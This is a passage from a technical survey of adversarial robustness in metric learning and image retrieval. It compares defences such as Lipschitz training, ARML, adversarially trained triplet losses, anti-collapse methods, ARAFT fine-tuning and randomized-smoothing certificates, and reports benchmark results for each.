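These are again mean L2 perturbations under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Lipschitz training makes no difference to this measure on CIFAR-10, although combining it with prototypes gave the most robust model there under FGSM and PGD. The increase on Imagenette is too small to trust, because the figure for the linear head on the ordinary embedding changed by more than that between two runs of the attack, from 0.36 to 0.46. Under PGD, the SVM head with Lipschitz training did best on Imagenette.

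Khan and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether Lipschitz training helps the linear and SVM heads on colour images. In their results section, they describe a clear improvement at small radii on both datasets, but in their discussion they say the improvement is confined to MNIST.

### What the prototype head changes

The prototype head is closer to a standard classifier than its name suggests. Let z be the embedding of the input and w_k the embedded prototype of class k. The squared distance between them is

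‖z − w_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2w_k·z + ‖w_k‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest linear score, w_k·z − ½‖w_k‖². With one prototype per class, all three heads therefore divide the embedding space with flat boundaries and differ only in where training puts them. The experiment is good evidence that comparing by distance does no harm, but the benefit must come from how Khan and colleagues fitted the prototypes, since a linear layer could compute the same decisions.

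Some of the benefit could also come from how the models were attacked. FGSM and PGD used the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, against the linear and SVM heads, but the GLVQ loss against the prototype head. Because the prototype head can be rewritten as linear scores, the cross-entropy attack could have been used on it too, and running both would have been a fairer test. Each attack also had only one random start. In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attacker maximised, which made the model look much more robust than it was.

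The experiment does not cover embeddings trained with a metric loss. Both embedding networks were trained on a classification loss, with or without the penalty, and the prototypes were added after training. A network trained on triplets might behave differently.

### The price of Lipschitz training

Lipschitz training adds little computation because it needs only one extra pass through the network for each batch of images, while adversarial training has to compute an attack on every image. Lipschitz training does reduce clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the weight given to the penalty. The table gives the percentage of sampled pairs that still broke the limit at the end of training, followed by clean accuracy in percent.

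| Weight of the penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 / 98.5 | 100 / 78.1 | 98 / 76.4 |
| 10 | 25 / 98.3 | 95 / 75.5 | 55 / 66.5 |
| 100 | 4 / 98.1 | 40 / 67.0 | 13 / 30.7 |

On MNIST, training can enforce the limit on nearly all the sampled pairs with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On Imagenette, a weight of 100 still leaves 13% of the pairs over the limit and lowers clean accuracy by 46 points. Khan and colleagues used a weight of 10 in their main experiments. Training applies the limit only to sampled pairs, so the 52.9% is an empirical result, not a guarantee.

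### Deep features in both families

Deep features explain the collapse of image retrieval under attack better than the use of a distance does, since ordinary deep classifiers collapse too. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 95.0% accuracy to zero at an L∞ radius of 8/255, and a classifier for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, fell from 60.6% to zero. The metric models that Panum and colleagues tested on birds, cars and products fell almost as far at a radius about a third as large. But the images, networks and tasks differ, so these results do not show which kind of model is more fragile.

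Tests that keep the decision rule and change the features are more informative. In Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST experiments from the third section, K-NN was easier to attack on embeddings from an ordinary network than on pixels, but slightly harder to attack on embeddings from an adversarially trained network than on pixels.

Higher clean accuracy does not protect a network either. Yadav and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with a much larger one. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but lost accuracy faster as the perturbation radius grew.

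### Metric losses that help classifiers

Some researchers have made classifiers more robust by adding a metric loss to their training, which seems to contradict the finding that learned distances are fragile. Mao and colleagues use a PGD attack on the classifier to produce the x of each triplet. The same-class example is a random clean image, and the other-class example is the closest one in the current batch, as measured in the network's internal representation. They train the network on the triplet loss and the usual classification loss together.

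Here are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, at an L∞ radius of 8/255. PGD used either 1 or 20 random starts, with 20 steps from each.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 87.1 | 45.7 | 45.2 |
| With triplets, random other-class image | 81.0 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| With triplets, clean image as x | 86.2 | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| With triplets, full method | 86.2 | 51.6 | 50.0 |

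The full method beats plain adversarial training by nearly five points under the stronger attack. When the other-class image is chosen at random, the triplet loss seems to add four points against PGD with one start, but almost all of this gain disappears with 20 starts. Random triplets often have little or no loss, as with VisualPhishNet, so the other-class image has to be close for the method to work.

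The results of Mao and colleagues do not contradict those for GMLVQ and LMNN. Those two methods train only on clean points, whereas the loss of Mao and colleagues falls only if the network keeps an attacked image close to its own class. Every model in the table except the first also used adversarial training. The experiment therefore shows that a metric loss can improve adversarial training, but does not test whether a triplet loss on clean images would help by itself.

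Their gains were smaller on other datasets. With 20 starts, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and from 19.3% to 20.5% on Tiny ImageNet at 8/255. Mao and colleagues also tested a K-NN rule with K = 50 on the internal representations. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 51.7% with the full method and 47.5% with plain adversarial training. They do not report attacking the K-NN rule itself, so an attack designed for it might lower its accuracy further.

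Other groups have also combined a triplet loss with adversarial training. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) proposes the triplet loss as an extra term for other defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) extends the idea to invariance attacks, which change what an image shows to a person while the model's output stays the same. A network that ignores more of its input would resist small perturbations better but would be easier to fool with invariance attacks, so the method uses one triplet term for each kind of attack. It takes the clean image as x and the attacked image as the same-class example. Mao and colleagues found this arrangement slightly weaker than the full method in their tests.

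## Training distances that resist perturbation

The most fragile distances in the earlier sections came from training on clean points alone. For a linear metric, the adversarial margin has an exact formula, so the training objective can include the margin or an approximation to it. Deep metrics have no such formula, and most defences for them train the network on attacked images instead.

### ARML: training on the margin

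Wang and colleagues designed ARML (adversarially robust metric learning) to make the smallest successful perturbation of each training example as large as possible. Ideally, it would choose M to minimise

(1/N) Σ_t ℓ(ε*(x_t; M)),

where ε* is the length of the smallest change that makes K-NN misclassify x_t. The function ℓ never rises as ε* grows; examples are −ε* and max(0, 1 − ε*). The calculation removes x_t from the reference set, because otherwise x_t would be its own nearest neighbour and 1-NN would classify every training example correctly.

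Computing ε* takes too long for large K, and even for 1-NN the exact algorithm provides no gradient for training. ARML therefore simplifies the lower bound in the third section, which combines the margins of many triplets. At each step, it randomly picks one same-class example x⁺ and one other-class example x⁻ from the neighbours of x_t under the current metric, and uses the adversarial margin of that triplet. If the triplet is in the wrong order, ARML lets the margin go negative instead of setting it to zero, so the gradient can correct the order.

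The margin of a random triplet is not a guaranteed bound. Compared with the full bound for 1-NN, a random same-class example can only make the margin too low, and a random other-class example can only make it too high. Wang and colleagues get the guarantee after training, by running the full calculation on the finished metric.

ARML represents M as GᵀG, which keeps M positive semidefinite for any G. G starts as the identity, so training begins with Euclidean distance. Each step updates G using the gradient of the loss, recomputes M and draws new neighbours. The objective needs no penalty on the size of M, since scaling M leaves every margin unchanged.

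The table gives exact 1-NN errors in percent, first on clean inputs and then at the L2 radius shown. USPS is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and radius | Euclidean | NCA | LMNN | ARML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice, 0.2 | 32.0 / 67.7 | 13.0 / 40.4 | 19.0 / 53.3 | 13.0 / 37.0 |
| Pendigits, 0.2 | 3.2 / 34.7 | 3.4 / 58.6 | 2.9 / 57.0 | 2.8 / 34.4 |
| Satimage, 0.15 | 10.8 / 64.2 | 10.3 / 71.0 | 9.2 / 66.5 | 9.5 / 60.5 |
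| USPS, 1.0 | 4.5 / 58.5 | 5.6 / 88.8 | 4.6 / 100 | 4.3 / 56.5 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 3.3 / 27.4 | 2.5 / 45.2 | 3.2 / 99.9 | 2.4 / 22.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 | 14.5 / 60.6 | 11.6 / 83.4 | 14.2 / 99.1 | 12.7 / 56.8 |

On Pendigits, ARML's error under attack is 22.6 points below LMNN's but only 0.3 points below that of Euclidean distance, so ARML mostly removes the harm that metric learning does there. On Satimage and the three image datasets, it improves on Euclidean distance by 2 to 5 points. On Splice, its gain over Euclidean distance is large, but NCA achieves most of that gain too, although ARML beats all the baselines there at every radius above zero. As the second section explained, no M can raise a triplet's margin above the distance to the midpoint of the two stored examples. Euclidean distance may already come close to that limit, which could explain the small gains on the other datasets.

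With 11 neighbours, the results are less clear. On Pendigits at radius 0.2, the true error is between 13.8% and 30.8% for ARML and between 15.5% and 31.6% for Euclidean distance. On Splice, NCA has a lower clean error than ARML (10.3% compared with 12.8%) and lower empirical and certified errors at radius 0.1, but ARML has the lower certified error from radius 0.2 upwards.

ARML takes little compute to train. On USPS, 100 iterations took 146 seconds on a CPU, compared with 66 for LMNN and 481 for NCA. Its certificates hold against any change to the query within the L2 radius, however much the attacker knows, but not against changes to the reference set. Adding one record close to the query can invalidate a certificate.

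### Adding a perturbation loss to LMNN

Yang and colleagues keep LMNN's objective and add a penalty on small adversarial margins. For a triplet with adversarial margin m and a desired margin τ, the perturbation loss is

ℓ_P = max(0, τ² − m²) if x is closer to x⁺, and τ² if it is not.

The full objective is LMNN's loss plus λ times the average of ℓ_P over all triplets. When a triplet is in the wrong order, ℓ_P is constant, so its gradient is zero and LMNN's loss has to correct the order. Once the order is correct, ℓ_P contributes a gradient until the margin reaches τ. One part of this gradient widens the distance margin, as LMNN does. The other part shrinks M most where M responds strongly to the difference x⁺ − x⁻, which reduces the denominator of the margin formula.

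Yang and colleagues compared this loss with three other ways to restrain M, each of which replaces LMNN's usual penalty on same-class distances. The log-determinant penalty keeps M close to the identity, the low-rank penalty favours metrics that use few dimensions, and the spectral-norm penalty limits the largest stretch. They used the 13 tables and the random noise described in the fourth section. The second and third columns below count the tables on which LMNN with the perturbation loss did at least as well as that row's method. The last two columns give percentage accuracy with noise.

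| Method | Clean | With noise | Segment | WDBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 11 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 88.2 | 95.9 |
| Ordinary LMNN | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 81.0 | 91.7 |
| Log-determinant | 11 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 86.2 | 96.3 |
| Low-rank | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 85.3 | 96.2 |
| Spectral norm | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Perturbation loss | – | – | 84.7 | 96.1 |

(Yang and colleagues count nine noisy tables against the log-determinant penalty, but their published accuracies give eight.)

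The gains over ordinary LMNN on clean data never exceed 1.2 points, which is less than the usual variation between splits, so the high counts there are weak evidence of improvement. The gains are larger with noise, but Euclidean distance still wins on six of the 13 noisy tables. The log-determinant penalty is a close competitor, even though it does not use the margin formula. The spectral-norm penalty helps least, perhaps because training can partly satisfy it by scaling down all of M, which does not change the adversarial margin.

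These tests cover random measurement error, which is much weaker than an attack of the same length. The loss, however, targets an attacker who alters the query within an L2 budget, and Yang and colleagues extend it to budgets that differ by direction. When principal component analysis first compresses the data, they measure the margin in the original features, where an attacker would make the changes. On high-dimensional data, adding the perturbation loss to the low-rank version gave better accuracy than adding it to ordinary LMNN, both with and without noise.

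Both ARML and the perturbation loss protect the order of neighbours. A verification system also needs the distance within a single pair to stay on the right side of a threshold. *On the Robustness of Metric Learning* (2022) derives an upper bound on the loss that an attacker can cause on a pair and adds that bound to the training objective.

### Adversarial training when examples share a loss

Adversarial training of a classifier alternates between perturbing each training image to raise the loss and updating the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each image has its own loss, so the attack can perturb each one separately. In metric learning with triplets, each loss depends on a query, an example from the same class and an example from another class. An attacker could perturb any or all of these, and a perturbation that harms one triplet may help another that contains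 the same image.

Panum and colleagues set out three ways to write the problem. In the first, the attacker perturbs the whole training set at once to maximise the total loss:

min_θ max_{z₁,…,z_n} (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ̂(zᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, zᵢ for any image within the permitted radius of xᵢ, and ℓ̂ for the average loss over all the pairs or triplets with xᵢ as the query. This is the most direct version, but ordinary training processes small batches and cannot attack every image together.

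The second version moves the maximum inside the sum, so that each pair or triplet has its own attack on one of its members. With the same-class example as that member, the loss of a triplet becomes

max_z ℓ_triplet(x, z, x⁻), with z within the radius of x⁺.

The third leaves the training images clean and adds a penalty on how far an attack can displace an embedding:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ̂(xᵢ) + λ max_z d(z, xᵢ)].

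Panum and colleagues perturb only the same-class example in their main experiments. They avoid changing the distances to other-class examples because training can become unstable when those distances are too small. They compute each perturbation in a single step from a random start to save time. The table shows Recall@1 in percent for the contrastive models, with an L∞ radius of 0.01 for both training and testing.

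| Collection | Ordinary: clean | Attacked | Robust: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 59.1 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 20.3 |
| CARS196 (cars) | 74.0 | 1.4 | 72.1 | 35.7 |
| SOP (products) | 71.8 | 0.7 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
| VisualPhish (web pages) | 78.2 | 35.7 | 76.8 | 56.7 |

On SOP, robust training raises Recall@1 under attack from 0.7% to 53.6%, but lowers it by 5.1 points on clean images. The robust triplet model reaches only 39.3% on SOP under attack, so the choice of loss matters. On the bird photographs, the robust model still loses about two thirds of its correct answers under attack.

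The true accuracies are probably lower, because the test attack has nearly the same goal as the training attack. Both push an image away from its own class. An attack that pulls the query towards another class might do more damage, as it did in the two-feature example in the third section. The experiment tests white-box attacks that slightly alter queries to push them away from their own class, but not attacks on stored images.

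### How embeddings collapse

Training a metric model against stronger attacks can make it collapse. *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* describes a collapsed model as one that places all its embeddings so close together that it can no longer retrieve similar images.

The triplet loss shows why this can happen. If all the embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and the loss equals α, usually 0.2. Suppose instead that the network keeps the classes apart, but a strong attack makes the same-class example 0.5 farther away than the other-class one. The loss is then 0.7. Mapping every image to the same point would lower it to 0.2, and no perturbation could raise it.

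Zhou and colleagues found that standard adversarial training caused such collapse in ranking models, so they tried weaker attacks. Their first defence perturbs all three images in a triplet to move their embeddings as far as possible from their original positions. Every ranking attack has to move an embedding, so a network that limits this movement should resist them all. The defence avoided collapse, but training was slow and the models did badly on clean images.

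Zhou and colleagues traced this to the uncontrolled direction in which the attack moves embeddings. An attacked embedding can land near any class, and the triplet loss may then push it the wrong way. The attack can also turn a difficult triplet into an easy one with zero loss, from which the network learns nothing. Their revised version leaves the query clean, which gives each triplet one fixed point. On Fashion-MNIST, they also tested a direct penalty on displacement, similar to Panum and colleagues' third formulation. An attack could then move embeddings by only 0.022 on average, but the embeddings must already have been crowded together, because an attack could also raise the cosine similarity between two random images to 0.964.

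The anti-collapse triplet, their later defence, chooses a direction. The attack perturbs x⁺ and x⁻ so that their embeddings move towards each other:

minimise ‖f(x⁺ + δ⁺) − f(x⁻ + δ⁻)‖.

Training then uses the clean query with the two perturbed images, and the model learns to separate the perturbed images from each other. If the attack succeeds completely, the query is equally far from both and the loss is exactly α, which collapse would not lower.

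### Controlling how hard a triplet becomes

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, set the strength of the attack directly. They define the hardness of a triplet as

H = d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻).

For embeddings of length one, a triplet's hardness H lies between −2 and 2. The attack perturbs all three images to raise H and stops when H reaches a chosen target. Setting the target to the triplet's original hardness gives ordinary training, and setting it to 2 gives full adversarial training.

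One option is to take the target from another triplet, picked by a different sampling rule. Zhou and Patel tried five sampling rules on the bird photographs. Of the 20 combinations that used different rules for the triplet and the target, ten collapsed. Most of the rest gave little robustness because the attack changed too few triplets.

A better target follows the progress of training:

target = −min(α, loss at the previous step).

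Early in training, the loss is high and the target is −α, where a triplet has zero loss. As the loss falls to 0.1, the target rises to −0.1 and the attack becomes stronger. The network can therefore learn a useful embedding before the perturbations become difficult.

The table compares these defences at an L∞ radius of 8/255, about three times the radius Panum and colleagues used. Each cell gives Recall@1 in percent, first on clean images and then under an attack that moves the query away from its own class and towards others.

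| Defence | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 | 62.9 / 0.0 |
| Embedding shift | 8.5 / 0.0 | 30.7 / 0.7 | 46.0 / 7.2 |
| Embedding shift, clean query | 13.6 / 1.1 | 31.9 / 5.4 | 47.2 / 20.5 |
| Anti-collapse triplet | 27.5 / 9.4 | 43.4 / 15.3 | 47.5 / 21.6 |
| Gradual hardness | 36.5 / 15.0 | 62.3 / 30.7 | 47.7 / 40.3 |

Gradual hardness is the best of these methods on all three collections, but most images still have a wrong nearest neighbour under attack. On cars, its clean Recall@1 is almost as high as the undefended model's, but it used a sampling rule that favours harder triplets, whereas the undefended model used random ones. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of their clean Recall@1 comes from this rule. The rule does not explain the method's whole advantage, since the anti-collapse triplet used the same rule and was less robust on birds.

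Both groups also report a robustness score from 0 to 100 that averages the results of several attacks. A high score can be meaningless by itself, because an attacker cannot move the embeddings of a network that gives every image the same one. When Zhou and Patel fixed the hardness target at 0, the bird model collapsed in this way and its clean Recall@1 fell to 0.8%, yet it scored 29.7, compared with 3.8 for the undefended model and 35.9 for the gradual-hardness model in the table.

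These defences cover attacks on stored images. On SOP, an attacker who alters a random product photo can move it from halfway down an undefended model's ranking to the top 0.1%. Against a model trained with gradual hardness, the same attack raises the photo only to 30.6% of the way down. The tests assume a white-box attacker with an L∞ budget. They leave out visible patches and new items an attacker designs from scratch, and none of the methods provides certified robustness.

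*Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling* argues that limiting hardness avoids collapse only by weakening the training attack, which also limits robustness. Its method perturbs queries and stored images separately. Kira and colleagues describe it as adapting the attack to how far the model has collapsed.

### Starting from a strong pretrained model

By 2026, robust training could begin with a large pretrained network instead of building an embedding almost from nothing. Kira and colleagues fine-tuned two place-recognition models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, whose Recall@1 an attack of 1/255 had reduced to almost zero. Their method, ARAFT, adds up three losses:

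- The model's original metric loss on clean images keeps ordinary retrieval working.
- A ranking loss requires the attacked query to be closer to a same-place image than to five images of other places.
- An anchor penalises ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², where f₀ is a frozen copy of the original model.

The anchor penalizes collapse, because f₀ maps different images to different points and the new model has to keep attacked images near those points. It also discourages the network from rearranging an embedding that already works well.

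For the ranking loss, ARAFT uses the same-place image that is farthest from the query. Protecting the closest one would be enough for a correct answer, but it would leave most queries with almost no loss. Using the farthest image raised average Recall@1 under attack on the validation images from 42.1% to 47.3%.

The results for SuperVLAD, averaged over four test collections, show the anchor's benefits and drawbacks. In these results, plain adversarial training uses a simpler ranking loss and no anchor.

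| Version of SuperVLAD | Clean Recall@1 (%) | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |

ARAFT is as robust as plain adversarial training at the smaller radius and loses ten fewer points on clean images, but plain adversarial training is more robust at the larger radius. The same settings worked on BoQ, where ARAFT reached 74.3% on clean images, 49.8% at the smaller radius, and 26.0% at the larger.

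Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On Pitts30k, ARAFT lowers clean Recall@1 by only 1.6 points, and Recall@1 is still 76.4% under attack at 2/255. On Nordland, where the seasons change between the stored photos and the queries, ARAFT lowers clean Recall@1 by 17 points, and Recall@1 falls to 3.7% at 4/255. Kira and colleagues chose a version that lost less than five points on their validation images, but the Nordland loss shows that an operator cannot rely on that figure elsewhere. Some of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself, since a copy of SuperVLAD fine-tuned without attacks lost 6.5 points on Nordland.

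The robustness does not seem to come from a weak test. Increasing the attack from 100 to 500 steps did not change the result, and accuracy fell to zero at a very large radius, as it should. But Kira and colleagues did not try attacks that work without gradients. ARAFT covers small digital changes to the camera image. It does not cover stickers or other physical objects in the scene, changes to stored photos, or radii well above the 4/255 used in training. At 8/255, it keeps at most 6.4%.

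Kira and colleagues took the anchor from FARE, a method that makes CLIP more robust without labels. A robust CLIP model can also work for general image search, as Croce and colleagues showed with photos of everyday scenes. When they attacked the query at 4/255, their best robust CLIP model still retrieved images with the right content, while DreamSim and LipSim did not. They judged these examples by eye, so the comparison is weaker evidence than their measurements on the unsafe-image filter in the fifth section.

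### Certificates for embeddings and retrieval

Training on attacked images leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. For standard classifiers, randomized smoothing (the vote over noisy copies from the previous section) can settle this within a limited radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the first tight L2 guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise, which works with any base classifier. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no perturbation shorter than

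(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Ordinary smoothing takes a majority vote over the classes predicted for noisy copies of an input, but an embedding network outputs a vector, not a class. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) therefore concludes that ordinary smoothing does not apply directly to 1-NN image retrieval. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to models that compare normalised embeddings with class prototypes, and derives its certificate from the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed model.

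The idea is to average the embeddings of the noisy copies:

g(x) = average of f(x + noise).

Each f(x) has length one, so its component in any direction lies between −1 and 1. Gaussian averaging limits how quickly such a component can change, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L = √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, for any network f. By the guarantee from the second section, the class of the nearest example therefore stays the same as long as the perturbation is shorter than (D⁻ − D⁺)/(2L), with both distances measured from g(x).

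For the triplet with distances of 0.5 and 0.8, noise with σ = 0.5 gives L = 1.6 and a guaranteed radius of 0.094. The guaranteed radius cannot exceed 1/L, which is about 1.25σ. The L∞ attack of 0.01 on 224-by-224 colour images allows an L2 change of up to 3.9. Covering that change would require σ to be at least 3.1 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and noise that strong would obscure the image. Smoothing can therefore certify robustness to small L2 changes, but this form of it cannot certify robustness to the perturbations that the adversarial training experiments used.

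The certificate holds for any perturbation within its radius, however the attacker computes it. In practice, software estimates g from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The guarantee also assumes that the stored embeddings stay fixed. If the system also smooths its stored images, and an attacker can alter both those images and the query, each distance can change by twice as much and the guaranteed radius halves. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can add a new image to the reference set, because that image can be close to the query without any perturbation.
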